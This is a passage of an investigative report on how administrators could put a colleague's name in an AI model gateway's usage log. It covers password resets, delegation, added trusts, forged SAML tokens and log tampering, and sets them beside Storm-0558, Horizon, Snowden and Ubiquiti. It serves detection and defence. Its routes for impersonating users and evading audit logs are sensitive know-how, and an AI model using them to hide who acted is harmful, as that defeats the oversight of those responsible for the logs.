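|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Bob, who reset Alice's credentials | Alice | Alice | Bob | Bob | Hidden until someone joins the logs |
| "Sign in as" button | Nothing (the application's own log should name both people) | Bob, entering the application | Alice, and Bob too if the application sends his name on | Bob | Bob as far as the application, then only the application | Preserved if the application sends Bob's name on; otherwise hidden until someone joins the logs |
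| Domain-wide delegation | The super-administrator who approved the program, perhaps years ago | The service account and Alice | Alice, sometimes with the program | Bob, if he ran the program on his laptop | The machine that ran the program | The program is hidden until someone joins the logs; Bob may be lost |
| Added trust | Bob, who added it | Alice, through the added provider | Alice | Bob | Bob | Hidden until someone joins the logs |
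| Changed username | Bob, who changed it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Bob | Hidden until someone joins the logs |
| Stolen signing key | Nothing | Nothing, or Alice if another provider accepted the forged token first | Alice | Bob | Bob | Lost, unless the device or network log leads to Bob |

The device and network columns depend most on Bob's choices. If he works at home on his own laptop, the device log has no entry for him and the network log has only his home IP address. Even if he uses the company's laptop, a device log that records only logins shows that he was at work, not that he sent the requests.

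These two logs may help Alice more. If her company laptop was asleep from 18:30 until 08:50, the requests came from another machine, but that machine could be a server where she had left an agent running.

### Joining the logs

An investigator joins the logs by matching the disputed session to a sign-in, then to a device, and then to any administrative change that could explain the name.

A log entry is easiest to match to a sign-in when both logs contain the same identifier. When a person signs in to Entra, Microsoft creates a session ID and includes it in every access token from that sign-in. Each token also has its own identifier. Both identifiers appear in Entra's sign-in log and in the logs for Exchange (email), SharePoint (files), Teams (chat) and Graph, the interface through which programs reach these services. Microsoft says that before it added these identifiers, investigators relied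 on complicated joins between tables, "often with limited accuracy".

Microsoft's list of logs with these identifiers doesn't include any log of model use. But a company that runs its own model gateway and accepts Entra's tokens could program the gateway to copy both identifiers into the usage log. After a reset, the joined entries might then look like this:

```
02:05   administrator log   bob reset alice's password
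02:10   sign-in log         alice   session=8c2   token=f41   device=laptop-0412
02:14   usage log           alice   session=8c2   token=f41   internal model   40 requests
        device register     laptop-0412 belongs to bob
```

The session ID would also help if Bob had changed his username for the gateway. The usage log would contain "alice" and the sign-in log "bob", but the session ID would be the same in both. Without shared identifiers, the investigator has to match entries by application and time, and should list everyone who opened the gateway in that period.

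The investigator can use the device ID in the sign-in log to compare the name with the machine. In the example, Alice's account signed in from Bob's laptop, which needs an explanation even if Bob's reset was legitimate. Microsoft records a device ID only for devices registered with the company or joined to its network, so a blank ID is weak evidence. Alice may have used her own phone. Microsoft also warns that Exchange's log omits the identifiers from some aggregated entries and from entries that background processes generate.

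The search for an administrative change should cover Alice's account and also the gateway's trusted providers and signing certificates, other people's usernames for the gateway, and the list of programs with domain-wide delegation. If users can reach the gateway through an application with a "sign in as" button, the investigator also needs that application's log.

How far back the investigator should look depends on the change. A reset may be weeks old if Bob kept the session open. Trusts and delegations can be years old, so the investigator should examine every one that was in force at 02:14. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, cites a federal rule that agencies keep Microsoft's audit logs for twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in cheaper storage. Even thirty months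 of logs may not go back to when an old trust was created. Administrator logs are small compared with usage logs, so a company could reasonably keep them for as long as the trusts they describe remain in force.

A match doesn't prove that Bob sent the requests, since the reset may have been legitimate or an intruder may have used his account. But the investigator has a specific question to ask Bob and a device to examine.

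### Sign-ins with no issuing event

If the investigator finds no matching sign-in at all, somebody may have forged the token.

Sygnia's *Detection And Hunting Of Golden SAML Attack*, which the security company wrote after the SolarWinds intrusions, explains how to test for this with Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). AD FS is Microsoft's software for a federation server on a company's own premises. When a user signs in through it, the server asks a domain controller, which checks credentials on a Windows network, for a ticket. It then validates the credential and issues a token, which the user presents to the application. Each stage leaves an event with a standard number:

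| Where the event appears | What it records | Genuine sign-in | Forged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain controller, event 4769 | A ticket request from the AD FS server | Present | Normally absent |
| AD FS, event 1202 | AD FS validated a credential | Present | Absent |
| AD FS, event 1200 | AD FS issued a token | Present | Absent |
| Application's log | A successful login | Present | Present |

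The test is to search for single sign-on logins that lack the matching events. An intruder might create a ticket request on the domain controller, but Sygnia says they can't authenticate to AD FS and so can't produce its usual events. Sygnia calls the method powerful because it relies on the basic difference between a genuine sign-in and a forged one.

The company must turn on the relevant auditing beforehand and collect logs from every federation server in the chain. Sygnia recommends treating each trust relationship as a separate pair and comparing what one side accepted with what the other issued. Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* adds that such attacks are possible with nearly any SAML provider, and that detection can be extremely difficult because the evidence comes from several sources.

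Sygnia also suggests adding a custom element to the tokens for each application and watching for logins where it is missing or wrong. A forger could copy the element but would have to know about it. AD FS event 1007 records the export of a certificate, so it may also show when someone took the key.

None of these tests detects an added trust. Bob's own provider can issue tokens that the company's federation server accepts, so the server's events look normal. Sygnia advises investigators to look instead for AD FS event 307, which records a configuration change, and the accompanying 510 events, which contain the details. An unfamiliar issuer domain in those details is the warning sign.

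LogRhythm tried Sygnia's test in *Analysis and Detection of Golden SAML Attacks* and found it harder to apply than it sounds. It first simplified the test, since event 1200 alone shows that AD FS issued a token. But when it charted one user's activity, it found many Office 365 logon entries and only one issued token. After a successful login, Microsoft puts a cookie in the user's browser, and the user doesn't need another token from AD FS until the cookie expires. Each logon before then therefore lacks an issuing event of its own, even though nobody has forged anything.

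An investigator could try to allow for this by searching back over the session's lifetime. If sessions lasted an hour, any logon without a token issued in the previous hour would be suspect. But LogRhythm found in Microsoft's documentation that sessions can last more than 90 days, and it considers time-based searches infeasible as a result. Alice's logon on 3 March could depend on a token from early December, and a token issued on any day in between would make a forged logon look legitimate.

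LogRhythm solved this by finding the logons that needed a new token. In Microsoft's sign-in logs, the `RequestType` field had one value when a user had to present a token from AD FS and another when an existing session was enough. LogRhythm compared only the logons that needed a token with the 1200 events, and wrote a rule that raises an alert when one of those logons has no match. The distinction didn't work for new users during a 14-day grace period for setting up their accounts. LogRhythm found the values by experiment, so a company should check that Microsoft's current logs still work this way.

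The test is simpler if the model gateway stores the identifier of the token that opened each session. The investigator can then look up that identifier in the sign-in log, however old the session is, as long as the company still has the log. A forged token would normally have an identifier that the identity provider never issued. A forger who had seen one of Alice's genuine tokens could copy its identifier, but the time or device recorded for the original sign-in might then not match the session.

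Rootguard's online guide, *Golden Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML)*, rightly says only that missing AD FS events "may be a sign" of a forged token. A log collector that stopped for ten minutes would produce the same gap. The investigator should look for other people's events from the same server in the same few minutes. If AD FS recorded tokens for three colleagues between 02:08 and 02:12 but none for Alice, a general logging failure is unlikely.

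A reliable result can clear Alice, because her own sign-in would have left an event, but it doesn't identify who made the token. To identify that person, the investigator needs the device and network logs, or evidence of who had access to the key.

### How the State Department noticed Storm-0558

The best-documented discovery of forged tokens began with a log of the emails people opened, rather than a log of sign-ins. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to China, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group signed its own tokens with a stolen Microsoft key, so Microsoft's email service treated it as the mailbox owners.

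The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The State Department had bought a more expensive Microsoft licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailbox contents. Its security staff used the log to list every application that normally opened mailboxes, and wrote rules, including one known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag departures from that pattern.

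On 15 June, the department's security staff noticed anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft that Friday. According to CISA and FBI, the staff had noticed an application ID that didn't normally access mailbox items in their systems. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity.

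Microsoft's investigators at first mistakenly assumed that the group was stealing correctly issued tokens, probably with malware on customers' devices, according to the company's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023). Relying on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. The Board says the stolen-token theory "proved fruitless".

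Over the following days, Microsoft's analysts compared the credentials that the email service had accepted with the tokens in Microsoft's own logs, and found that they didn't match. This was in effect Sygnia's test, applied to a cloud provider. On 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft discovered that the tokens were signed with a key it had created in 2016. The key was for consumer accounts and should not have worked for a government department's email. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021.

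Because the group used the wrong key, the rest of the investigation was much easier. No Microsoft system signed tokens for business email with a consumer key, so Microsoft could search for that combination and treat every match as the intruder's. If the group had stolen the correct key, its tokens would have looked like legitimate ones, and Microsoft would have had to check every token against its records of the tokens it had issued.

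The State Department could not have run the missing-event test itself, because Microsoft held the issuing records. It could detect a problem only because its own log covered activity after sign-in. CISA later reproduced the group's method, except for the forgery, and concluded that the intruder could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. For a model developer, the closest equivalent is a usage log that records the calling program, the machine and the model as well as the user's name.

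Other victims had trouble reconstructing what the group had read. Microsoft could switch on the better logging for the Commerce Department, but couldn't supply records it had never collected. Microsoft first told the department that the group had accessed its data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to provide logs free after lawmakers criticised it for charging extra for them, CIO Dive reported.

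The State Department's success is hard to copy. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The department's rules drew on three years of experience with unusual access to mailboxes, and its staff followed up alerts even though similar ones had turned out to be harmless.

### Too many alerts

A company could try to catch substituted names as they happen by checking every model session automatically. The difficulty is that real cases are so rare that even a very accurate check will mostly raise false alarms. Take an invented company with 3,000 staff, each of whom starts 20 model sessions on each of 250 working days. Suppose that three sessions in a year have a substituted name, and that the check detects 90% of such sessions and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others:

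```
3,000 × 20 × 250       = 15,000,000 sessions a year
15,000,000 × 0.01%     = 1,500 false alarms
3 × 90%                = 2.7 real cases detected
2.7 ÷ (1,500 + 2.7)    = 0.18%, or about 1 alert in 560
```

Only about 0.2% of the alerts are real. The security team would get six alerts every working day and find a real case about once every four months. At twenty minutes an alert, reviewing them would take 500 hours a year. People who have dismissed several hundred alerts in a row may well dismiss the real one. For half the alerts to be real, the check could flag at most one innocent session in about 5.6 million.

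The missing-event test compares exact identifiers, so it shouldn't mistake an unusual session for a forged one. But if one issuing event in 10,000 fails to reach the company's log store, the test will also produce 1,500 false alarms a year.

The company can increase the share of alerts that are real by checking fewer sessions. If only 100 people may use its unreleased models and they start 500,000 sessions a year, the same check raises 50 false alarms. If all three real cases are among those sessions, about one alert in twenty is real, and a small team could reasonably investigate all the alerts.

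Another approach is to raise an alert only when an unusual session follows a recent reset. If each of the 3,000 employees has one reset a year, a given person is in the week after a reset about 2% of the time. That would cut 1,500 false alarms to about 30 if resets and unusual sessions were unrelated. In practice the number would be higher, because someone who loses a phone while travelling would meet both conditions. The rule would also miss any impersonation that doesn't involve a reset.

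### Reviewing changes instead of sessions

The same company might make about 40 changes a year to its federation trusts and domain-wide delegations. That is less than one a week, so someone could review them all by asking who requested each change, which users it affects and whether it is still needed. Someone other than the administrator who made the change should review it and confirm the reason with the team that supposedly requested it.

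This review is a much better use of time than checking the 1,500 alerts, because one trust or delegation can put almost any employee's name in a log, and few people have a good reason to create one. The review should catch new trusts and delegations if the reviewer knows what legitimate changes look like.

It misses the other routes. Bob can use a delegation that the company approved years ago without changing anything. The application's log records sessions started with a "sign in as" button, and using a stolen signing key leaves no change to review. Resets and username changes do appear in the administrator log, but they aren't on the list of 40.

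Adding all 3,000 resets would make the review unmanageable, but the company could add resets for the 100 people with access to unreleased models, about 100 more entries a year. It could also add any username change for the model gateway where the new username already belongs to someone else, which should be rare. For stolen keys, it still needs the missing-event test, and for old delegations, it needs to compare the program's activity with the jobs it was supposed to run.

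### Heavy agent use as cover

Looking for unusual amounts of activity under Alice's name is becoming less useful, at least at companies that develop frontier models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measured how much the company's researchers use AI agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once.

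If Alice works like this, forty extra requests at 02:14 are unlikely to stand out. Bob's using $60 worth of the model in her name would add only 2.5% to a median day. Her agents now routinely work at night and run several sessions at the same time, which might previously have suggested an impostor.

Normal use is also changing too fast for a fixed threshold. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put median use at just over $600 a day in mid-August, with the heaviest tenth of researchers above $7,000. If the company had set an alert at twice the median in August, it would have flagged at least half its researchers by October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that recent growth had been about that fast. The growth began before August. *The Shift to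 Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

The State Department's method should hold up better because it looked for an unfamiliar application, regardless of how much mail it opened. A model developer could similarly look for a program, machine or model that is new for a particular user. New tools will cause some false alarms, but an employee who doubles the number of agents she runs on the same server won't set off the alert.

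### Logs that one administrator can alter

The comparisons above assume that nobody has edited the logs. Suppose Bob administers both the identity provider and the system that stores copies of the company's logs. After resetting Alice's password and using the model, he deletes the reset and the sign-in from the stored copies. The usage log now has a session with no issuing event, so the investigator may spend weeks looking for a stolen signing key. If Bob can also add entries, he could invent a sign-in from Alice's laptop, and the sign-in and usage logs would then both show Alice as the user.

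The identity provider's vendor may still have the original logs, but perhaps not for long. The Board describes 30 days as a standard period for keeping logs, and it heard that this limit may have hidden when Storm-0558's intrusion really began. If the company first looks into Alice's case after the originals have expired, it will have only the copies that Bob controlled.

An auditor should therefore ask who can edit, delete or stop collecting each log. If a separate team runs the network log on a system where Bob has no account, that log can contradict a false sign-in entry. But if Bob can alter all five logs in the table, their agreement is no better evidence than an entry in any one of them.

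## Three cases of privileged users and other people's names

Bob is invented, but people with his kind of access have put other people's names in real records. The three best-documented cases come from a post office network, an intelligence agency and a maker of networking equipment. None involves a model's usage log, but they are useful evidence of how people discover that a record names the wrong person.

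### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon in all its branches. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, used it to record every sale and payment. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. Many paid the difference themselves, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of others. More than 500 subpostmasters sued, and the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) set out in detail how the system had worked.

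The privileged users worked for Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon. Its specialist support team of about 30 people could remotely add transactions to a branch's accounts. The team needed some power of this kind to correct errors that faults had caused in the accounts.

In the first version of Horizon, which the Post Office used until 2010, each entry included a counter number. Low numbers belonged to counters in the branch and higher ones to Fujitsu's servers, so an entry from a server was recognisable. But Fujitsu's staff could also insert an entry under the number of a counter that the branch was using. The software then added the user ID of whoever was logged on there, or left the ID blank if nobody was. Simplified, two entries might look like this:

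```
counter 1   user=postmaster   payment out   £200     (made by the subpostmaster)
counter 1   user=postmaster   payment out   £200     (inserted by Fujitsu)
```

The words in brackets would not be in the record. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office, agreed in court that the second kind of entry would look to the subpostmaster as if it came from the branch. He had learned this only in the weeks before the trial.

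Staff used ordinary counter numbers because downstream systems ignored entries with a number outside the normal range, so a correction with an unusual number might have had no effect. Godeseth said that staff tried to mark their corrections in other ways, such as using counter 11 for a correction to counter 1 or attaching a comment with the number of the fault report. A subpostmaster could have noticed counter 11 in a branch with two counters, but the comments were visible only in the audit data, which subpostmasters couldn't open.

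In 2007, Fujitsu inserted an entry into a branch's accounts to cancel a sale of 1,000 US dollars, then worth £484, which Horizon had recorded without the matching payment. The Post Office knew about the repair. An engineer wrote that the branch was unaware of the problem and that "it's best that the branch is not advised". Two days later the branch's currency stock was $1,000 short, and another Fujitsu employee attributed this to "a genuine loss at the branch". Fraser rejected that explanation and found that the repair had made matters worse. The subpostmaster would have had no way to connect the shortage with Fujitsu's entry.

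#### What the later logs recorded

The online version that replaced the old system in 2010 had a tool for inserting corrections. Counter number 99 identified its entries as corrections, and the one documented insertion had the subpostmaster's consent. But privileged users didn't have to use the tool. The expert witnesses for both sides agreed that a role called APPSUP let its holder do almost anything in the branch database. Fujitsu's design allowed the support team this role only temporarily, in emergencies, but the whole team had it for years. "When we go off piste we use appsup", one of them wrote in 2011.

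In the same exchange, a Fujitsu architect wrote that any unaudited write access to the branch database was a security breach. Yet there were no logs of privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when these users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. Godeseth confirmed this and accepted that people with one of the other powerful roles "could log on to the database and do an awful lot of damage".

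Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019. The Post Office's expert reviewed the same logs and found the figure, roughly one use every working day, consistent with them. Stephen Parker, a senior Fujitsu manager, disputed the number without examining the logs. He expected most uses were support work that left transactions unchanged, but couldn't rule out exceptions. He may well have been right about most of them, but nobody can tell from the logs for the years before July 2015.

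#### Fujitsu's assurance in 2017

Two years before the judgment, Fujitsu had been much more confident. *Database Security in Horizon Online* (Jenkins, 2017), a note written after the accountancy firm Deloitte raised concerns about privileged users, accepted that such users could in theory alter the record. But it concluded that tampering would "almost certainly be detected" because the various logs would not match.

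The argument rests on several real protections. Each message from a counter had a serial number, so a missing or extra message would leave a gap or a duplicate. The counter also signed its messages with a key that it created when the user logged on. Every night the system copied the day's messages to a separate store, which privileged users could not access, and sealed them. Someone who altered only the branch accounts would therefore leave them inconsistent with the sealed messages. To alter the messages as well, they would have had to act before the nightly copy, and they would still have left traces in the log of privileged users.

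This is a reasonable design, and an investigator looking for Bob would also compare independent logs. But Jenkins describes gaps in it. The log of privileged users recorded their actions only from July 2015. For earlier years, the note proposes checking each log-on against the paperwork for an approved change. Fraser found that Fujitsu's change records were piecemeal, that some dated from after the event, and that the person who requested a change was often the one who monitored it. A privileged user could also remove entries from the newer log. The removal would be recorded, but some details would be lost. Nobody examined these logs regularly, although a recent outside audit had reported no problems.

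The note says that on the older system, an entry inserted at a server would be clearly visible because of its counter number. That was true, but the note gave no similar assurance about entries inserted at a branch counter, which were the ones that could have the subpostmaster's ID. Godeseth's first witness statement went further, saying that all inserted entries would have a server's number. He got this from Jenkins and had to correct it.

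The note's last argument is that subpostmasters counted their cash daily and would notice at once if someone had manipulated the figures. Many did notice that the figures were wrong, whatever the cause, and reported it. Fujitsu's records show staff attributing faults to the user even where nothing in the file pointed to user error. In one case, an engineer had watched a branch's screen register presses overnight when nobody was there, and Fujitsu still closed the report as "No Fault in Product".

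#### How the insertions came to light

In 2015 the Post Office said publicly that there was no evidence that anyone had altered branch transactions remotely. Richard Roll, a former member of Fujitsu's support team who gave evidence for the subpostmasters, did most to change that position. In November 2018 Parker called Roll's account "inaccurate and misleading". By the time the Fujitsu witnesses appeared in court the following spring, they had accepted that Roll was right about the insertions. Fraser found that Parker had given the impression that Fujitsu could not make them, even though he knew it could.

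The court also wanted to know how often Fujitsu had inserted entries. Parker's team searched its fault reports but left out one of the commands that staff had used to make insertions. A colleague added it during the trial and found more cases, but there is still no reliable total. Fraser concluded that most of the problems put to Godeseth would never have come to light without the lawsuit.

None of this shows that inserted entries led to anyone's conviction. The judgment made no findings on individual branches, and the insertions it describes were repairs. The case centred on software faults, which Fraser found had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. Some also recorded actions under a person's name. At a branch in Dalmellington, the subpostmaster moved £8,000 to a mobile branch and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her £24,000 short on paper. Godeseth said the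 fault made it look as though the user had repeated the action. Fujitsu later found 112 such incidents at 88 branches.

When a subpostmaster denied making an entry, the Post Office's logs were too weak for either side to rule out that a privileged user had inserted it. For years the Post Office treated that doubt as if it counted against the subpostmaster.

People still dispute who knew about these problems and when. The first part of a public inquiry's final report concluded that Post Office bosses "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the report would appear in September at the earliest, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

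### The NSA in 2013

Edward Snowden was a contractor who worked as a system administrator at a US National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists many secret documents. That August, NBC News reported, citing unnamed officials, that he had obtained some of them by using the profiles of colleagues with greater access. As an administrator, he could create and change user profiles and use them himself. The officials said the agency had already identified several occasions when he had used colleagues' profiles.

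The access records therefore contained the names of people who had not opened the files. According to NBC, investigators looked for conflicts between the records and what the named people were doing at the time. If an employee was on holiday when someone used her profile to download a secret document, she probably had not downloaded it. This test depends on leave records, which a system administrator would not normally control. It would miss any download that Snowden made under the name of someone who was at work that day.

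Later accounts described simpler methods. In November 2013 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their passwords by saying he needed them for his job. In February 2014 the NSA sent Congress a memo about a civilian employee. The employee, who resigned, had admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, a credential for the agency's internal network, to reach information he knew Snowden was not allowed to see. According to the memo, he also typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge.

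Snowden had denied the Reuters account a few weeks before the memo. "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of coworkers", he wrote in an online question-and-answer session. His denial conflicts with the memo's claim about the captured password, but it doesn't address whether colleagues willingly lent him their credentials or whether he used his administrator powers to act under their names.

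The memo is better evidence than the press reports because the agency put its name to it and part of it rests on an employee's confession. But the employee hadn't noticed the theft, so the claim that Snowden captured the password must come from other evidence, which the memo does not describe. The number of colleagues involved is even less certain, since the figure of 20 to 25 comes only from unnamed sources.

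The logs would differ depending on which version of events is true. If Snowden changed a colleague's profile, a good administrator log should record the change under Snowden's name. If the colleague typed a password at Snowden's desk, there would be no change to record, and the best clue would be a sign-in to the colleague's account from Snowden's computer. The public has seen none of these logs, so outsiders can't use them to decide between the versions.

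In the public accounts, Snowden first drew attention by failing to return to work. Reuters reported in June 2013 that his absence had led the government to begin an urgent search for him days before the first stories appeared. He identified himself in the *Guardian* that month. Six months later, officials told the *New York Times* that they might never know everything he had taken, partly because he had used other people's passwords and partly because the Hawaii site lacked up-to-date monitoring software. Even though the NSA knew who was responsible and had enormous resources, it apparently couldn't separate all of his activity from that of his colleagues.

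### Ubiquiti in 2020

Nickolas Sharp came closest to doing what Bob does, because he tried to make his colleagues look guilty. He was a senior developer at a New York technology company and administered its Amazon cloud systems. Prosecutors never named the company, according to SecurityWeek, but The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identified it as Ubiquiti, a networking equipment maker.

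In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, Sharp used his administrator access to download gigabytes of confidential data. He changed the company's log retention policies to reduce how long it kept its logs. He also changed the names of session files so that his colleagues would seem responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023). The department does not say which colleagues he chose or whether the company ever suspected them.

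The company then put him on the team that dealt with the breach. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. In return he offered to give back the data and reveal a supposed weakness in the company's systems. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

Sharp had hidden his home network address with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays a user's traffic so that websites see the service's address instead. The address was exposed when his home internet connection came back after an outage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021). The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* adds that the address was logged while he was copying code from GitHub, a code-storage service run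 by another company.

Investigators also connected the VPN traffic to an account bought through Sharp's PayPal account in July 2020, about six months before the theft. When FBI agents searched his home in March 2021, he told them that he hadn't used the service before the breach and that somebody else must have used his PayPal account. The outage was lucky for the investigators, but they might have caught him without it, because the purchase was in payment records that an Amazon administrator could not change.

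A few days after the search, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown hacker had gained full administrator access to the company's Amazon accounts. The company's shares fell by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion. Outsiders could not easily dismiss his story, because a hacker with stolen administrator credentials could have left similar log entries.

He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison that May. By then he admitted taking the data, but said that it began as an "unsanctioned security drill" that had made the network safer. The judge rejected that explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). This is the only one of the three cases in which a court has established who acted under the false names, and the court had his confession to rely on.

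### Where the evidence was

In each case, the evidence that exposed the wrong names came from outside the records the privileged users controlled. Sharp could change how long his employer kept its logs, but not GitHub's record of his home address or PayPal's record of his purchase. An NSA employee confessed to lending his certificate. A former Fujitsu engineer described the insertions in court, and the lawsuit forced the company to search its own files.

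For much of Horizon's history, the evidence didn't exist. If a log records only that a privileged user was connected from 14:00 to 14:40, no later investigation can recover what that person did. This harms honest administrators too. A Fujitsu employee who used APPSUP for a harmless repair in 2012 can't prove that it was harmless, just as a subpostmaster can't prove that she never made a disputed entry.

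An AI company could repeat Ubiquiti's mistake by asking Bob to investigate Alice's entry. Sharp's team presumably chose him because he knew the systems well. Most companies would make the same choice, since the few people who understand an identity provider are usually the ones who run it. At the least, someone without administrator access to the logs should save copies before the team starts work.

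### The cases that nobody can list

An impersonation that left no evidence would never have become known. Because of this selection effect, the cases can't show that impostors always leave evidence somewhere.

Suppose that twenty administrators misuse colleagues' names. Ten are careless, and investigators catch half of them. Ten are careful, and investigators catch 2% of them:

```
10 × 50%          = 5 careless cases known
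10 × 2%           = 0.2 careful cases known
5 ÷ (5 + 0.2)     = 96% of known cases are careless
```

In this invented example, someone who studied only the known cases would think almost every impostor was careless, when half were not. The real cases fit this pattern. Snowden announced what he had done, and Sharp demanded money from his employer and then spoke to the press. The U.S. Secret Service (2023) describes how a cloud engineer named Brody, after a bank fired him in March 2020, used an unreturned company laptop to delete the bank's code and some of its logs. He also opened sessions in his former colleagues' names and left taunts for them in the code. Someone who quietly asked an unreleased model forty questions as Alice would attract much less attention.

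Some cases may also be missing because the impersonation succeeded completely. When that happens, the company believes the log, disciplines Alice and closes the case. Anyone who later counts past incidents will find a solved case of misuse by Alice and count it as a success for the logs. Many Horizon cases looked like this before the lawsuit. The subpostmaster had repaid the money or been convicted, and according to the Post Office's file, the computer record was correct.

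There are also reasons not to assume that hidden cases are common. Most people who misuse their access don't need a colleague's name, and those who want one generally need unusual powers or a colleague's help. Companies may settle other cases privately, however. The three cases prove that privileged users can put other people's names in a record and that it can take years to find out, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

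A board member who hears that the company has never had a case of administrator impersonation should be reassured only if its logs are good enough to reveal one. A company with poor logs would be even more likely to have a clean history. Fujitsu was in this position in 2017, when it said its latest audit had found no problems.

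## Deciding who was behind a disputed entry

Suppose the log shows forty requests from Alice to an unreleased model at 02:14 on Tuesday. Her manager asks her about them on Wednesday, and she says she was asleep. The investigator has Alice's denial and a log entry that names her, and knows that dozens of her colleagues had the power to act as her.

The order of work matters because some evidence will soon expire and an early suspicion affects what people look for afterwards. A sensible order is to preserve the records, list everyone who could have acted as Alice, look for the trace each of them should have left, and then test the innocent explanations.

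### From the denial to the evidence

The investigator should start by copying records that neither Alice nor the administrators control. These include the identity provider vendor's own copies of the sign-in and administrator logs, the network team's records and the building's door records. The investigator should copy them in the order they expire. The investigator also needs Alice's laptop and phone, because she is a suspect too.

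Each copy should be a complete export with a hash value, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* explains that matching hash values can show that a copy is identical to the original. It also describes an undercover agent who pasted his chat logs into a word-processing document, which became the only record after his computer was wiped. The court excluded the document after a defence expert pointed to likely errors. The department considers that ruling unusually strict, but a screenshot Bob took of the administrator log would be open to the same objection.

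A hash value computed on Wednesday can't reveal a change made to a log on Tuesday. The law firm Hogan Lovells discusses a case in which American Express failed to authenticate its own electronic records, and the central issue was what had happened to them between storage and trial. The investigator therefore needs to know who could edit each log before the copying began.

The list of people who could have acted as Alice should reflect the permissions in force at 02:14, since someone may have held a role for only an hour. It might contain four super-administrators, 25 help-desk staff and 30 engineers who can use a service account with domain-wide delegation. Explanations that involve no impostor should also be considered. In *Follow the trace*, a doctoral thesis on weighing forensic evidence, Vink (2025) considers a suspect who denies knowingly downloading illegal files. The files may have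 been downloaded by another person, by an automated process, or by the suspect unknowingly. Any of these explanations could also apply to the entry under Alice's name.

For each route on the list, the investigator looks for the log entry it should have left, such as a reset, a changed username or a new trust. The investigator should also record searches that find nothing, and whether the log would have recorded the event. In Vink's invented case, the suspect's computer has a remote-access program but no logs of its use that day. A remote intruder was therefore possible, but the missing logs are evidence against one if the program normally keeps logs.

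Suppose the search finds that Bob reset Alice's second factor at 01:34, forty minutes before the session, and that the session began with a sign-in from a phone her account had never used. That looks bad for Bob, but the innocent explanations still need testing:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice replaced her phone | A purchase record, or a recording of her call to the help desk | Her old phone confirms a sign-in the next morning |
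| She left an agent running | A transcript that starts with her instruction on Monday evening | The requests came through the new sign-in, which the agent couldn't have used |
| Someone used a key she had shared | The gateway accepted an API key, and a colleague's script ran at 02:14 | The gateway accepted a sign-in token, so the requests didn't use the key |

The investigator should ask Alice about her phone, agents and keys before showing her the logs. If she then volunteers that she lost her phone, her account is independent evidence, whereas if she has already seen the reset in the logs, she may be fitting her story to it.

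### Weighing the reset and the new phone

An investigator can combine the findings using odds. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that among disputed entries like this one, someone else acted in one case for every 99 in which the named person did. The prior odds that someone else acted, before anyone looks at the logs, are then 1 to 99.

Each finding then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if someone else acted than if Alice did. A second-factor reset shortly before the session has a probability of 0.5 if someone else acted and 0.005 if Alice did, so it is 100 times likelier in the first case. A new device has a probability of 0.9 if someone else acted and 0.03 in an ordinary session of Alice's, which looks like another factor of 30:

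```
Prior odds that someone else acted      1 : 99
Reset             0.5 ÷ 0.005           × 100
New device        0.9 ÷ 0.03            × 30
Result            3,000 : 99            97%
```

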